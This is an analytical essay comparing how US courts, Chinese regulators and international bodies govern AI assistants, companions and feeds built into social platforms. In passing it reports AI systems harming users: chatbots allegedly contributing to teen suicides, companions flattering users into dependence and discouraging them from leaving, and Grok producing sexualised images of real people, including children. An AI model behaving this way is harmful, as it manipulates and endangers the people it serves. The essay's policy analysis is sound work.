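Lawyers for a 20-year-old woman known as K.G.M. sued over the product's design instead. They argued that infinite scroll, autoplay, constant notifications and beauty filters made Instagram and YouTube a "digital casino" for children, according to Michigan Public's *Jury orders Meta and Google to pay woman $6 million* (2026). On 25 March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found both companies negligent. Fox Business' *Jury finds Meta, Google liable in landmark social media addiction trial* reports $3 million in compensatory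 damages, of which Meta owed 70%, and another $3 million in punitive damages. Meta's total share was $4.2 million, about as much revenue as it took in every 11 minutes in 2025.

*Jury finds Instagram and YouTube liable* (Huamani and Ortutay, 2026) reports that the verdict could influence thousands of similar suits. Those suits matter more than the sum K.G.M. won. If 2,000 people won as much, the companies would owe $12 billion.

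Both companies said they would appeal. Meta argues that teenagers' mental health is "profoundly complex and cannot be linked to a single app", as Michigan Public's *Jury finds Meta and Google negligent in social media harms trial* (2026) reported. Meta has a point, since many things can make a teenager unhappy and one woman's case can't show how a feed affects teenagers in general. But the jury had to decide only K.G.M.'s case, and it deliberated for nine days after hearing about her life and medical records.

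The companies also argued that the First Amendment's protection of free speech covers how they present lawful content. The trial judge rejected this argument and the Section 230 defence, and in June refused to overturn the verdict, according to Daily Journal's *Judge upholds $6M social media addiction verdict against Meta, YouTube* (2026). In August a federal appeals court unanimously rejected Meta's and TikTok's claims of immunity under Section 230 in related cases, according to Ars Technica's *Meta can't stop states' $1.4 trillion lawsuit from going to trial* (2026).

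The free-speech argument may do better on appeal. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court treated a platform's selection of posts under its own standards as protected expression. It left open whether feeds that respond only to users' behaviour are also protected, and recommenders trained on engagement signals fit that description fairly well. Companies also take a risk if they call a feed their own speech. In *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024), another appeals court reasoned that Section 230 doesn't protect TikTok's recommendations if they are its own speech.

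State governments have won much more money than individuals. A New Mexico jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million for breaking the state's consumer protection law, one day before the K.G.M. verdict. The other states' case ended in the August settlement. *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* (Ortutay, 2026) reports a $17 billion settlement covering 47 states, while other accounts give $18 billion and 48 states. The states accused Meta of designing addictive features, hiding their dangers and collecting data on children under 13 without their parents' consent.

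Meta agreed to a hard daily time limit for children, pauses in their use, and no push notifications during school hours. It will also limit "like" counts and check ages more thoroughly. Critics of engagement-based ranking have complained for years about several of the feed design features these changes affect. But Ortutay's list doesn't include changes to Meta AI, so a child who reaches the limit on Instagram might switch to a chatbot.

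### Lawsuits over a chatbot's own words

Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies in October 2024. Her 14-year-old son had died by suicide after months of conversations with Character.AI's characters. She argued that the product was defective and that the company had failed to warn users about it. She also sued Google and the company's two founders. According to families who sued, the founders had developed the underlying technology at Google before leaving in 2021.

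Section 230 is much less useful to a company in a case like this. It protects a company from liability for information from "another" provider, and the law defines a provider as anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing the information. Suppose someone asks our network's assistant about a local teacher, and it repeats a false accusation. The network can argue that a user provided the accusation if the assistant quoted a post, but not if the assistant invented it. Many answers are between these two cases, because the assistant rewords what hundreds of people have posted. A company could argue that it only organised their information, but the model still produced the wording, which is sometimes what makes an answer harmful.

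A company that produces the words itself has a weaker defence under Section 230 but a more direct argument under the First Amendment. K.G.M.'s lawyers could separate autoplay from the videos it played. Garcia's lawyers could criticise Character.AI's age limits and lack of warnings in the same way, but part of the complaint was about what the characters had written.

FIRE, a free-speech organisation, supported an immediate appeal in Garcia's case and argued that AI output deserves the same protection as expression with any other tool. A related concern is that writers and developers will avoid difficult subjects if a jury can punish them for the actions of a tiny fraction of their audience. On the other side, law professor Mary Anne Franks pointed out in Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech* that even speech isn't always constitutionally protected,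 and that some states make it a crime to tell someone to commit suicide.

In May 2025 the judge declined to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech at that early stage and let the case continue. In January 2026 the defendants settled it along with four others, as Duffy reported in *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms*. The settlement spared the family a trial, but it also meant no higher court ruled on whether an AI's words are speech or a product.

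Other cases may answer the question. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide, sued OpenAI over his conversations with ChatGPT, and the Social Media Victims Law Center filed seven more suits against the company in November 2025, according to AEI, a think tank. OpenAI has denied that its product was responsible for Raine's death (Fortune, 2026). These cases concern a standalone chatbot, but the same arguments would apply to one inside a platform.

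### Protection that comes after an injury

A court can compensate Garcia's family but can't undo the loss. The states sued Meta in 2023, and millions of children kept using the disputed features for the nearly three years it took to reach a settlement.

Lawsuits can still protect later users. Character.AI stopped under-18s from having open-ended conversations with its characters in November 2025, before it settled with Garcia. The sums can also be large. $17 billion is about 8.5% of Meta's 2025 revenue, whereas the DSA caps fines for a breach at 6% of worldwide turnover. A company that expects to pay this much has a strong reason to test its next product carefully, but it may also make its assistant refuse every conversation about suicide, even with people who need to talk.

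### Age checks and privacy

Rules for minors work only if a company knows who is a minor. Most of California's protections for children apply when the operator "knows" a user's age, so a company that never asks has fewer duties. Many 9-year-olds use services meant for people over 13, so asking users to type in a birthday probably does very little to keep younger children out.

Better age checks usually require an identity document, a face scan or analysis of a user's behaviour. Adults must then also give up some anonymity, because a company can't identify children without checking everyone. In October 2025 the chat platform Discord announced that hackers might have obtained images of identity documents from about 70,000 users, many of whom had submitted them to prove their age. A company could reduce this risk by having a separate service confirm only that someone is over 18, but many users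 would reasonably hesitate to trust that service too. If a feature is also bad for adults, such as an assistant that tries to stop people from leaving, changing it for everyone would be simpler.

### Uneven laws and harms without a plaintiff

California's SB 243 gives teenagers a right to sue that New York's AI companion law doesn't. Large companies may apply the strictest state's rules nationally because building one product is cheaper, but they don't have to. In December 2025, Trump signed an executive order directing officials to challenge state AI laws and draft a national replacement that leaves lawful child-safety rules in place. That exception makes child protection one of the safer subjects for a state to regulate, and it gives states a reason to describe wider worries about AI as worries about children.

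Many of those wider worries don't fit consumer law or the courts. If a slight bias in our network's assistant decided a close election, no voter could prove that it had changed their vote. Nor could any one person prove harm if the assistant made public debate a little angrier or sent fewer readers to local newspapers. State attorneys general can bring some cases without an individual victim, as New Mexico's did, but they still need to show that the company broke a consumer law. A biased assistant that makes no false promises to its users may not break one.

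## The view that the state should set the values platform AI promotes

The Chinese government treats harms that nobody can easily sue over, such as a feed that makes a whole country angrier, as a main reason to regulate platform AI. The EU and the UK mostly tell companies which harms to reduce, while China also names the values that feeds and assistants must promote and keeps a register of the systems that could influence the public.

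### How the government explains its approach

Zhuang Rongwen heads the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator. In *以网络生态治理更好服务国家造福人民*, an article for a Communist Party journal, Zhuang (2026) writes that online space carries public opinion and spreads values. Zhuang argues that a healthy internet helps more than 1.1 billion users unite, while a foul one weakens shared values and social order. Zhuang therefore extends regulators' work beyond individual posts to algorithms, large models and agents.

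Some of this overlaps with the EU's DSA, which also covers harm to civic discourse, but in China the Party decides what a healthy internet looks like. Zhuang is open about the Party's own stake in this, and quotes President Xi Jinping's warning that if the Party fails the test of the internet, it will fail the test of staying in power.

### What recommenders must promote

China's rules on recommendation algorithms took effect on 1 March 2022. Article 6 requires companies to "uphold mainstream value orientations" and spread "positive energy", a Party phrase for uplifting content (*Internet Information Service Algorithmic Recommendation Management Provisions*, translated by DigiChina, 2022). Article 11 applies this to the most visible places, including front pages, trending searches and pop-up windows, and requires companies to give staff a way to intervene manually. If our network operated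 in China, its editors might have to put a story about a flood rescue above the posts the recommender scored highest.

Article 8 prohibits algorithms that lead users into addiction or excessive spending. This comes closer to regulating the ranking objective than the DSA does. But Article 8 doesn't define addiction, so officials have a lot of room to decide when a popular feed has become addictive.

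Several of the user rights resemble European ones. Companies must explain a recommender's basic principles, purposes and main workings, much as Article 27 of the DSA requires. They must also let users turn off recommendations or choose a version that ignores their personal characteristics, similar to the DSA's feed without profiling. The Chinese right applies to services of any size, and users can also delete the tags that a company uses to target them, such as "new parent".

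Other articles protect particular groups. Companies may not show minors content that could lead them to copy dangerous acts, or use recommendations to get them addicted. The rules also cover software that assigns work. Suppose couriers can finish a trip in 25 minutes by running red lights, and a delivery app shortens everyone's deadline to match. Article 20 requires the company to protect couriers' pay and rest, and to improve how its algorithms set working time and rewards.

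The registry covers services with "public opinion properties" or "social mobilization capabilities", roughly those that can shape what people think or get them to act together. Within 10 working days of starting the service, the company must file the type of algorithm, its uses and a self-assessment. If the documents are complete, regulators have 30 working days to issue a filing number, which the company must display with a link to the public information. Regulators check only that the documents are complete at this stage, so a filing number doesn't show that the algorithm is safe.

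### What assistants may say, and how platforms label AI content

The measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023, apply the same idea to what an assistant writes. AGORA's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) reproduces them in English. Article 4 requires services to uphold the "Core Socialist Values", an official list of twelve values that includes patriotism, harmony, democracy and freedom. The article also bans content that incites subversion or harms the nation's image, and requires companies to prevent discrimination.

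Article 9 makes the company responsible as the producer of the content, so a Chinese company has less room than an American one to blame a false answer on users' posts. A company that discovers illegal output must stop it, correct the model and report to the authorities. Services that can influence public opinion must also undergo a security assessment and file their algorithms, and inspectors can make companies explain where their training data came from.

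Rules on labelling followed in September 2025. AGORA's *Measures for Labeling of AI-Generated Synthetic Content* (2025) describes two kinds of label, one that people can see and one in the file's metadata, which software can read. A platform must check the metadata of what users upload and then show one of three notices:

- The content is AI-generated, if the metadata identifies it as such.
- It may be AI-generated, if only the user who posted it says so.
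- Someone at the platform suspects it is AI-generated, if neither of these applies but the platform detects signs of it.

These rules go further than the EU's marking duty because they make platforms read the marks, but they still leave a gap. Geopolitechs' *CAC Tech Bureau Head on China’s AI-Generated Content Labeling Rules* relays an official's explanation that the CAC did not make detection mandatory and designed the system around what platforms could afford. Someone who screenshots a fake picture creates a new file without the original metadata. If they don't declare that it is AI-generated, the platform will label it only if it notices.

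### Dependence on companion AI

The CAC published draft rules on human-like AI on 27 December 2025. Five government bodies issued the final version on 10 April 2026, and it took effect on 15 July. The rules apply to AI that imitates a human personality and offers sustained emotional interaction. They don't cover customer service, work assistants or educational tools unless those also do this.

Carnegie Endowment (2026) saw the draft as a move beyond content control towards wider social risks. Chinese policy discussions often cited Megan Garcia's lawsuit over Character.AI. Xinhua's *China introduces rules to rein in AI companion bots* (2026) also reports a 2025 survey of more than 8,500 Chinese minors in which over 20% said they only wanted to chat with AI rather than real people. The figure is high enough to explain the government's concern, though the minors who said this had not necessarily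 given up their friends.

The final text, which the law firm City-Yuwa (2026) translated as *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法*, bans several practices that other laws do not easily cover. A company may not aim to replace users' social lives, control their psychology or make them dependent. Its AI may not flatter users so much that they become dependent and their real relationships suffer. The AI must also end the conversation when a user asks to leave. The flattering assistant from earlier sections could break all three rules if it counts as offering emotional interaction.

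Companies must also remind all users of the time after every two hours of continuous use, and show a pop-up saying the content is AI-generated to anyone who seems dependent. They may not offer minors virtual partners or relatives, and children under 14 need a guardian's consent for any other human-like service.

### The missing human takeover

Article 11 of the December 2025 draft, published by Huanqiu, required companies to have a person take over the conversation when a user clearly said they intended to kill or harm themselves. Companies also had to contact the user's guardian or emergency contact.

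The final rules drop the takeover, so software could handle the whole conversation. If a user shows extreme emotions, the AI must try to calm them and encourage them to seek help. If someone's life is clearly in danger, the company must intervene by offering assistance or by other necessary means, and must still contact the guardian or emergency contact.

Cost may be part of the reason. If one in 10,000 of our network's 200 million users said something like this each week, its staff would have to take charge of 20,000 conversations. But the remaining duty brings in a relative instead of someone with training, which could be dangerous. If a teenager were suicidal because her father beat her, the app would have to contact him.

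Dong Huijuan and Wang Bin (2026) argue in *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现* that the final rules define terms unclearly and divide vulnerable people too crudely. They would add users' mental state as a factor. This seems right, since a severely depressed 35-year-old may need more protection than a cheerful 70-year-old.

### One companion from filing to inspection

Suppose our network wants to launch a companion in Shanghai, built on another company's model. If the developer has already filed the model with the CAC, the network only needs to register its app with the local office. If the network had trained its own model, it would have to go through the full filing.

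Before launch, the network assesses the companion's safety and sends the report to Shanghai's internet regulator. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) lists what the report must cover, including the training data, how the service recognises users in crisis, users' ages and how long they use it. App stores must also check the assessment and filings before they list the app, so the network can't get it listed by promising to send the documents later.

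At sign-up, the network asks for each user's age and an emergency contact. It displays the model's name and filing number in the app, and must file its recommendation algorithm within 10 working days of launch. It must assess the companion again when it reaches 1 million registered users or 100,000 monthly users, whereas the DSA's strictest duties start at 45 million monthly users in the EU.

After that, Shanghai's officials review the network's reports every year. They can order a new assessment, inspect its offices or summon its executives. The maximum fine is 200,000 yuan (about $30,000) even if someone has been hurt, which is tiny by EU standards. Large companies have more to fear from the regulators' power to shut the service down.

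### What enforcement has changed

By 31 October 2026, companies had filed 1,245 generative AI services and registered 955 apps or functions built on filed models, according to 国家互联网信息办公室's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). Of the 133 services filed in September and October, only one offered human-like interaction.

Several of the largest companies chose to drop such features. Tencent removed its companions from the assistant Yuanbao in June. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *China's AI companion rules force Doubao, Qwen shutdowns* that Alibaba's Qwen and ByteDance's Doubao switched off custom agents in July, and that users protested about losing their chat histories. Sixth Tone's *China Bans AI Romantic Partners, Virtual Relatives for Minors* (2026) adds that Doubao let users move their data to Maoxiang, another ByteDance app, and that other companion apps reported an influx of users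 and began checking identity documents. So at least some people moved their companions elsewhere instead of giving them up. Zhang (2026) argues in *China’s crackdown on AI companions won’t fill the emotional void* that policymakers should do more for people who turn to AI for comfort.

The CAC and three other agencies had begun a campaign against harmful feeds in November 2024. Its targets included repetitive recommendations that create "information cocoons", manipulated trending lists, unfair treatment of couriers, and higher prices for loyal customers, according to Cai Ming of the law firm Guantao. Companies had to inspect themselves by the end of the year, and officials would evaluate them in January, Fortune (2024) reported.

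Platforms changed some features. Dou (2025), in *Douyin, Xiaohongshu, Other Platforms Tweak Algorithms*, describes a tool on Douyin, China's version of TikTok, that lets users review what they have watched and adjust their preferences. Xiaohongshu added an "Explore More" button. But a CAC official admitted that some features worked poorly and that feeds still fell short of public expectations. In Shanghai, inspectors told 12 platforms and websites to fix problems such as managing user tags incompletely and not disclosing the principles behind trending lists, according to MLex's *12 platforms, websites in Shanghai urged to fix algorithm flaws following inspections* (2025).

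A later campaign covered shopping, travel and delivery apps. By May 2026, 14 platforms had adopted 63 measures and made 139 commitments, according to TechNode's *China orders major tech platforms to tighten algorithm rules* (2026). The delivery company Meituan changed its rules on overtime and on how it assigns orders to riders.

These numbers show that companies respond to the regulator, but counting commitments doesn't measure whether feeds became less addictive or riders got more rest. Zhang Nan, Yan Tao and Zhang Teng (2024), in *如何实现“黑箱”下的算法治理？*, think that filing and transparency both have limits as ways to govern recommenders. They recorded what recommenders showed from a user's point of view, and could measure differences between platforms without seeing the code. Regulators could run such tests at scale before and after a campaign, which would give much better evidence than the number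 of new buttons.

### Censorship and the state's own choices

The same rules that protect lonely teenagers also serve censorship. Article 8 of the human-like AI rules bans both encouraging suicide and "historical nihilism", the Party's term for accounts of history that undermine its own. An AI companion could be obeying the same article when it refuses to help someone hurt themselves and when it refuses to discuss the 1989 Tiananmen Square killings.

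The 2022 rules have a similar double purpose, restricting companies' power to steer public opinion with algorithms while letting the government choose the direction. Article 14 prohibits companies from manipulating trending lists or hiding information to influence public opinion, which seems like a rule many critics of Facebook would want. Article 11 requires companies to favour approved values in those same lists, and Article 13 restricts them to news from state-approved organisations.

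Official figures also make it hard to separate protection from censorship. Chinese authorities removed 828 million items of "illegal and undesirable information" and acted against 170 million accounts between 2021 and 2025, according to Zhuang's article, translated in Cowhig's *PRC Net Censors Took Down 828 Million Items* (2026). Xinhua's *China cracks down on AI misuse* (2026) reports that a separate campaign against AI misuse had removed more than 5.61 million items by September 2026. Many of these items were presumably scams or fake videos that almost anyone would want removed, but neither total shows how many would have been lawful criticism in other countries. China Digital Times' *Meeting the Challenge of the Internet by Banning All Online Criticism* (2026) covers the online reaction to the Xi speech that Zhuang quotes, which critics read as meaning a ban on all online criticism.

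Nobody outside the Party is in a good position to correct its choices. Users can complain to the CAC about a company, but the rules give them no way to challenge the values themselves. Unlike the DSA, the rules also don't provide for independent auditors or give outside researchers access to platform data. Zhuang, the head of the CAC, judges whether feeds are healthy and also promotes the Party's message as a deputy head of its propaganda department.

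Defenders of the Chinese approach can reply that private companies also impose values without anyone's consent, and that a government can at least claim to act for the public. An interview study covering Chinese news organisations, published by Columbia Journalism Review, found that traffic, engagement and advertising revenue were key reasons for personalising news and outweighed many worries about its effects. A feed built this way promotes whatever holds people's attention.

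This argument is a good reply to anyone who thinks a feed would be neutral without government interference, but it is a much weaker defence of state control. People who dislike Instagram's values can try another app, and journalists can criticise Meta freely. A state's values apply to every app, and the state can also remove criticism of them. State control also doesn't replace commercial values, because Douyin still sells advertising and tries to keep people watching. Chinese users therefore get a feed that serves both the company and the Party, and it continues to promote the Party's values even if they turn off personalisation.

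## The view that governments should agree common principles

Our network operates in more countries than any one law covers. EU law requires it to assess its assistant before launch, but 140 million of its users live outside the EU, in perhaps a hundred countries, many of which have no comparable law. A country with 500,000 users could pass one, but the network might switch off the assistant there or treat the fines as a small cost of doing business. Supporters of international bodies such as the UN and the OECD, a group of 38 mostly wealthy countries, want governments to agree on what they expect of AI, so that small countries don't have to bargain with large companies alone.

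They also think governments already share a set of values in human rights. More than 170 states have joined the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which protects free expression and privacy and forbids discrimination. These rights belong to everyone a platform affects, whether or not they use it. The rights also cover harms that the victim can't see. If a platform shows an advertisement for an engineering job mostly to men, a woman who would have applied may never find out. In December 2026 a committee of PACE, the parliamentary assembly of the Council of Europe, warned that AI can make discrimination "less visible and more difficult to challenge".

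Common definitions would also save work. If one country counts a feed-ranking system as AI and its neighbour doesn't, a platform operating in both needs a different list of its AI systems for each, and the two regulators can't easily compare the incidents it reports.

### What the agreements ask of platforms

The OECD adopted its AI Principles in May 2019 and revised them in May 2024. By then, 47 governments had signed up, counting the EU as one. Under the principles, organisations that develop or use AI should make people aware that they are dealing with AI and let them challenge outputs that harm them. They should also explain outputs in plain language "where feasible and useful". That wording would let our network either show which posts its assistant used for an answer or decide that no explanation would be useful. The 2024 revision added that people should be able to override, repair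 or safely retire a system that risks causing undue harm.

UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture, addresses platforms more directly. In its 2021 recommendation on AI ethics, 193 member states agreed that online services should be transparent about how they select and moderate content, and that users should have access to diverse viewpoints. They also agreed that people should be able to refuse an AI that imitates a human and ask for a person instead. This goes further than the EU's AI Act, which requires only disclosure for most assistants. UNESCO's 2023 guidelines on digital platforms add that companies should assess risks to human rights before making significant design changes, much as the DSA requires before they introduce critical new functions.

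In the Global Digital Compact of September 2024, UN members called on platforms to explain in local languages how their recommenders work and how they use personal data. They also asked companies to give researchers access to data, with safeguards, and to identify AI-generated material. The language request could matter a great deal to users outside Europe and North America, because someone who reads only Amharic can't understand an explanation in English.

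Only one of the main agreements can create legal duties:

| Agreement | Whom it addresses | Binding? | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| OECD AI Principles | Governments and organisations that develop or use AI | No | The OECD reports on governments' progress |
| UNESCO recommendation | Mainly governments | No | Governments report on themselves |
| UNESCO platform guidelines | Governments, regulators and platforms | No | No body has power to enforce them |
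| Council of Europe convention | Countries that ratify it, and the EU | Yes, once in force | A conference of the parties and national oversight bodies |
| G7 Hiroshima code | Organisations that develop advanced AI | No | Companies report on themselves |
| UN Global Digital Compact | Governments, with requests to companies | No | UN members plan a review in 2027 |

### The Council of Europe's treaty

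The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation of 46 countries, separate from the EU. Its convention on AI, which opened for signature in September 2024, requires countries that ratify it to ensure adequate transparency and oversight, including ways to identify AI-generated content. These countries must also assess risks to human rights and democracy, give people remedies for violations, and try to protect people's ability to form opinions freely. This last duty could plausibly cover a social media feed or AI assistant that sways an election.

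The treaty is much weaker on private companies. A country can apply the treaty's duties to them directly or take "other appropriate measures", the option Ukraine chose. According to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, the EU declared that it would apply the treaty to companies through the AI Act, and that other EU laws might contribute. Our network's European users therefore get almost nothing new. The treaty could still make it harder for later lawmakers to remove the transparency rules these users already have under the AI Act, because EU laws must comply with treaties that the EU has joined.

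But the treaty is not yet in force, because it needs five ratifications, including three from Council of Europe members. The Council of Europe (2026) counted 21 signatories on 15 June, and the Dutch Treaty Database lists only one ratification, by the EU on 15 May. The EU isn't a member of the Council of Europe, so at least three of the next four ratifications have to come from members. No EU country has signed separately, which leaves countries such as the UK, Norway and Switzerland to provide them. Even if four countries ratified in mid-December 2026, the treaty would not take effect until 1 April 2027. Irish Tech News reported that the United States was among the first to sign, but signing alone doesn't bind it to the treaty.

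### The Hiroshima reports

In 2023 the G7, a group of seven large advanced economies, issued the Hiroshima code of conduct for organisations that develop advanced AI. It sets out 11 actions, such as reducing risks and helping people recognise AI-generated content. Since February 2025, companies have been able to report on how they follow the code. *The HAIP Reporting Framework* (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) describes the first version of the questionnaire as 39 mostly open-ended questions with no page limit. Companies write their own answers and the OECD publishes them.

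The OECD "does not review, screen, verify, or redact" what companies write in their reports. By the end of November 2026 it had published about 60, including ones from Microsoft, Amazon, OpenAI and Anthropic. There are also reports from a Korean preparatory school and the company that runs the Paris metro, but none from Meta, X or TikTok, so there is no information about several of the world's largest social feeds.

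Google did take part, and its first report, *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025), is a good test of what the exercise reveals about AI inside a platform, since Google runs Search, YouTube and the Gemini app. The report is fairly informative about launches. Google tests a product internally, then with trusted outsiders, then with a small share of its users. It releases products in stages by country and language, and requires extra testing and safeguards before offering them to anyone under 18. After launch, staff check whether a known fault in one product has appeared in others. Google also describes its watermarks for AI-generated content and reports that Search, YouTube and its advertising business were adopting a standard for recording how content was made and edited.

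Some of this is specific enough to check. For example, if Google released a new assistant to teenagers and adults on the same day, a journalist could ask what extra testing it had done for the teenagers.

However, the report contains no test results. A reader can't learn from it how often Google's AI answers are false, how often a failed test delays a launch, or what share of the AI-generated videos on YouTube carry a label. Google doesn't explain how YouTube ranks videos or how Search decides when to show an AI answer, although AI Overviews already had more than a billion users. The report mentions policies on suicide and self-harm, but not emotional dependence on an assistant. For test results, Google refers readers to its model cards and technical reports. It says it publishes these "regularly", but the one for Gemini 2.5 Pro came weeks late.

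Bogen and colleagues reviewed the first 24 reports and found that many questions on the form asked only whether an organisation did something, not how. This is partly why most answers were general and hard to verify. Companies described their testing programmes but rarely gave error rates, and often didn't make clear which practices were already in place and which they only planned. The reports were also hard to compare because thirteen organisations described company-wide practices, ten combined these with details of specific models, and one concentrated on its models.

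The OECD released a second version in May 2026 that combines tick-box answers with written descriptions and includes questions about AI agents. OECD's *Governing agentic AI*, published on 1 December, covers 31 reports. Of the organisations that reported, 26 build or deploy agents, and 20 of those described specific ways to identify the risks. Only eight described assessments that covered the whole system, including the tools, data and other systems an agent can reach. Those eight have the right approach for a platform, because an agent that can open someone's email and bank account is far more dangerous than the same model in a chat window without that access. Readers would want to compare agents like Meta's Muse, but Meta is not on the list of organisations.

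### From a principle to a law

Non-binding principles might still matter if lawmakers later copy them. A possible example is the rule that people should know when they are dealing with AI. The OECD adopted it as a non-binding principle in May 2019, and the European Commission proposed it as law in April 2021. It has applied under Article 50 of the AI Act since August 2026, with large fines for companies that break it.

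The OECD probably doesn't deserve most of the credit, though. In 2018 California passed a law against using bots that pose as human to sell people something or influence their vote. The EU's own expert group recommended disclosure in April 2019, a month before the OECD did. The Commission could well have proposed the same rule without the OECD principles. The Council of Europe's treaty also calls for disclosure, but its drafters finished it after the EU had settled most of the AI Act, so it is unlikely to have been the source.

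The OECD's definition of AI is much better evidence of influence. It defines an AI system as a machine-based system that infers from its input how to generate outputs such as predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. The OECD adopted this wording in November 2023, while EU lawmakers were still negotiating the AI Act, and the final Act uses almost the same words. According to one of the Act's recitals, the definition should align closely with the work of international organisations. The Council of Europe's treaty and California's SB 53 have similar definitions.

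This affects which products the law covers. A feed that uses people's clicks to learn which posts to recommend fits the OECD's definition, while a feed that lists the newest posts first probably doesn't. Our network's lawyers can therefore start with roughly the same list of AI systems in Brussels and California, even though the legal duties in the two places are very different.

The Hiroshima questions also overlap with EU rules. OECD's *Bridging frameworks* reports a study by CeSIA, a French AI safety centre, which found that 80% of the questions in the second version address matters covered by the AI Act or its code of practice. Of these, 58%, or about 46% of all the questions, aligned strongly or partially with the EU rules. A company that has prepared evidence for EU regulators can reuse much of it in a Hiroshima report. The overlap is weak evidence that the Hiroshima process shaped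 the law, since the EU had adopted the AI Act before the reporting began.

Human oversight has moved more slowly from principle to law. The OECD and UNESCO both call for it, but the AI Act's article on it doesn't apply yet and won't cover most feeds and assistants.

### The UN panel and the largest powers

The UN now has a body to establish the facts that governments might agree on. In August 2025 the General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and a regular Global Dialogue where governments discuss AI. The panel has 40 members from every region, who serve until February 2029 and publish a report each year. It released its first report, the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), on 1 July 2026, five days before the first dialogue opened in Geneva.

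According to UN News (2026), the panel found that AI developers carry out many safety assessments themselves, and that the world needs stronger independent evaluation and common standards. Google's Hiroshima report is a good example of the problem. But the panel's role is scientific, so its members review existing research and cannot make a company hand over its test results. They will therefore have trouble filling the gaps that companies leave.

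The vote to appoint the panel was 117 to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against and China and Russia in favour (Euronews, *UN creates first global AI safety panel as tech insiders sound alarm*, 2026). Despite the margin, US opposition matters because the country is home to Google, Meta, X and OpenAI. Without its help, other governments that agree on what these companies should do would still have to enforce it one country at a time. Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, had told the UN Security Council in September 2025 that the US rejected attempts by international bodies to govern AI centrally. The US also announced in July 2025 that it would leave UNESCO at the end of 2026.

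China's support doesn't mean it agrees with Europe about values. China accepted UNESCO's recommendation, including its commitments to free expression and diverse viewpoints, yet its rules for human-like AI ban "historical nihilism". UNESCO has no court that could decide whether the ban is compatible with those commitments. So our network could run an assistant that discusses the Tiananmen Square killings with users in Paris but refuses to with users in Shanghai, and the French and Chinese governments could both say they follow the recommendation.

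Even governments with similar values could disagree about what the principles require. Suppose a user asks the assistant about an unproven accusation against a politician. Free expression and the public's interest in an election are reasons to answer, while the politician's reputation and the risk of spreading a falsehood are reasons to be careful. The principles list all these concerns without specifying which should prevail. That vagueness probably helped 193 governments to agree, but it leaves the hardest decisions to the company.

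### Whether reporting can lead to binding rules

Supporters of these agreements can accept most of this and still argue that common definitions and reporting have to come first. A regulator can't require companies to keep false answers below 2% until people agree on what counts as a false answer and how to measure it. The OECD released a common framework for reporting AI incidents in early 2025, which ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) describes as a step towards standardised reporting worldwide. If governments used it, an official in Kenya could learn that an assistant had given children dangerous advice in Brazil a month earlier.

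Bogen and colleagues found that writing a Hiroshima report can also help an organisation clarify who is responsible for what and notice gaps. They recommend that companies state which parts of a report an outsider has audited, and that governments consider favouring companies with meaningful reports when buying AI. Such a preference would give companies a financial reason to take part without a new treaty, but it would have less effect on a social network that earns nearly all its money from advertising and has little to sell to governments.

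Companies can easily avoid reporting for now, because publishing nothing rarely makes the news, whereas a vague report gives critics something to quote. According to the OECD, more than 50 organisations had pledged to use the second version of the Hiroshima form, but only 31 submitted reports between June and September 2026. Others may still follow, and the OECD's *Inside AI risk management* gives 15 January 2027 as the deadline for inclusion in its next full analysis.

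Privacy law is the best precedent for the supporters' argument. The OECD published non-binding privacy guidelines in 1980, and the Council of Europe opened a binding treaty on personal data the following year. When the EU passed its first data protection law in 1995, it stated that the law's principles gave substance to those in the treaty. So international principles can become strong law, through some of the same organisations. But the EU's first law came 15 years after the guidelines, and it took another 23 years before companies faced fines of up to 4% of their worldwide turnover. If our network replaces its assistant's model every six months, it will use 30 models in 15 years. So governments have good reason to put the shared definitions into their own laws now, without waiting for a treaty to impose the duties.

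## Which rules apply when an assistant is built into a platform

An enforceable law has to specify who must do what, though international principles can leave this vague. Suppose a student uses our network's assistant to turn a classmate's photo into a fake sexual picture, then posts it. Lawmakers could attach the duty to the service where the picture spread, to the model that was able to make it, or to the product, meaning the finished assistant. A duty attached to the product would require protection against misuse wherever people use the assistant.

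The choice of rules matters most when one model is available both inside a social network and in its own app, because the same image can then fall under different rules depending on where someone made it. Under recital 118 of the EU's AI Act, a platform's DSA assessment is presumed to cover the matching duties in the AI Act too, but someone first has to decide which AI belongs to the platform. Regulators in Brussels and London have spent much of 2026 on that problem, mainly because of Grok.

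### How Grok spread sexual images on X

X has used Grok since 2024 to generate text and images and to add background information to posts, according to SCL's *European Commission investigates Grok and X recommender systems* (2026). People could also mention Grok in a public thread and ask it to change a photo someone else had posted, and the new picture appeared as a public reply.

In late 2025 and early 2026, many users asked Grok to undress people in photographs. In *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, Vergnolle (2026) explains that users needed only a picture and a few words, and that some of the victims were children.

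xAI seems to have done little to prevent this. Vergnolle cites reports of internal documents suggesting that the team in charge of preventing major harms had two or three people for most of 2025. Vergnolle also argues that xAI removed safeguards or never built them because it wanted speed, edginess and a higher market value. A tiny team doesn't prove that motive, but it makes it hard to believe that anyone tested the image tool properly.

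In early January, X limited Grok's image generation in public replies to paying subscribers. This reduced the number of people who could misuse the tool, but also meant that X was charging for it. Later that month, Crowdfund Insider's *Grok Targeted by EU for Possible DSA Transgressions* (2026) relayed reports that Elon Musk would stop Grok from making revealing or sexualised images in places where this was illegal. Such a limit presumably depends on the user's location, so it would not protect a woman in Dublin from a user in a country without such a law.

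### How many images there were

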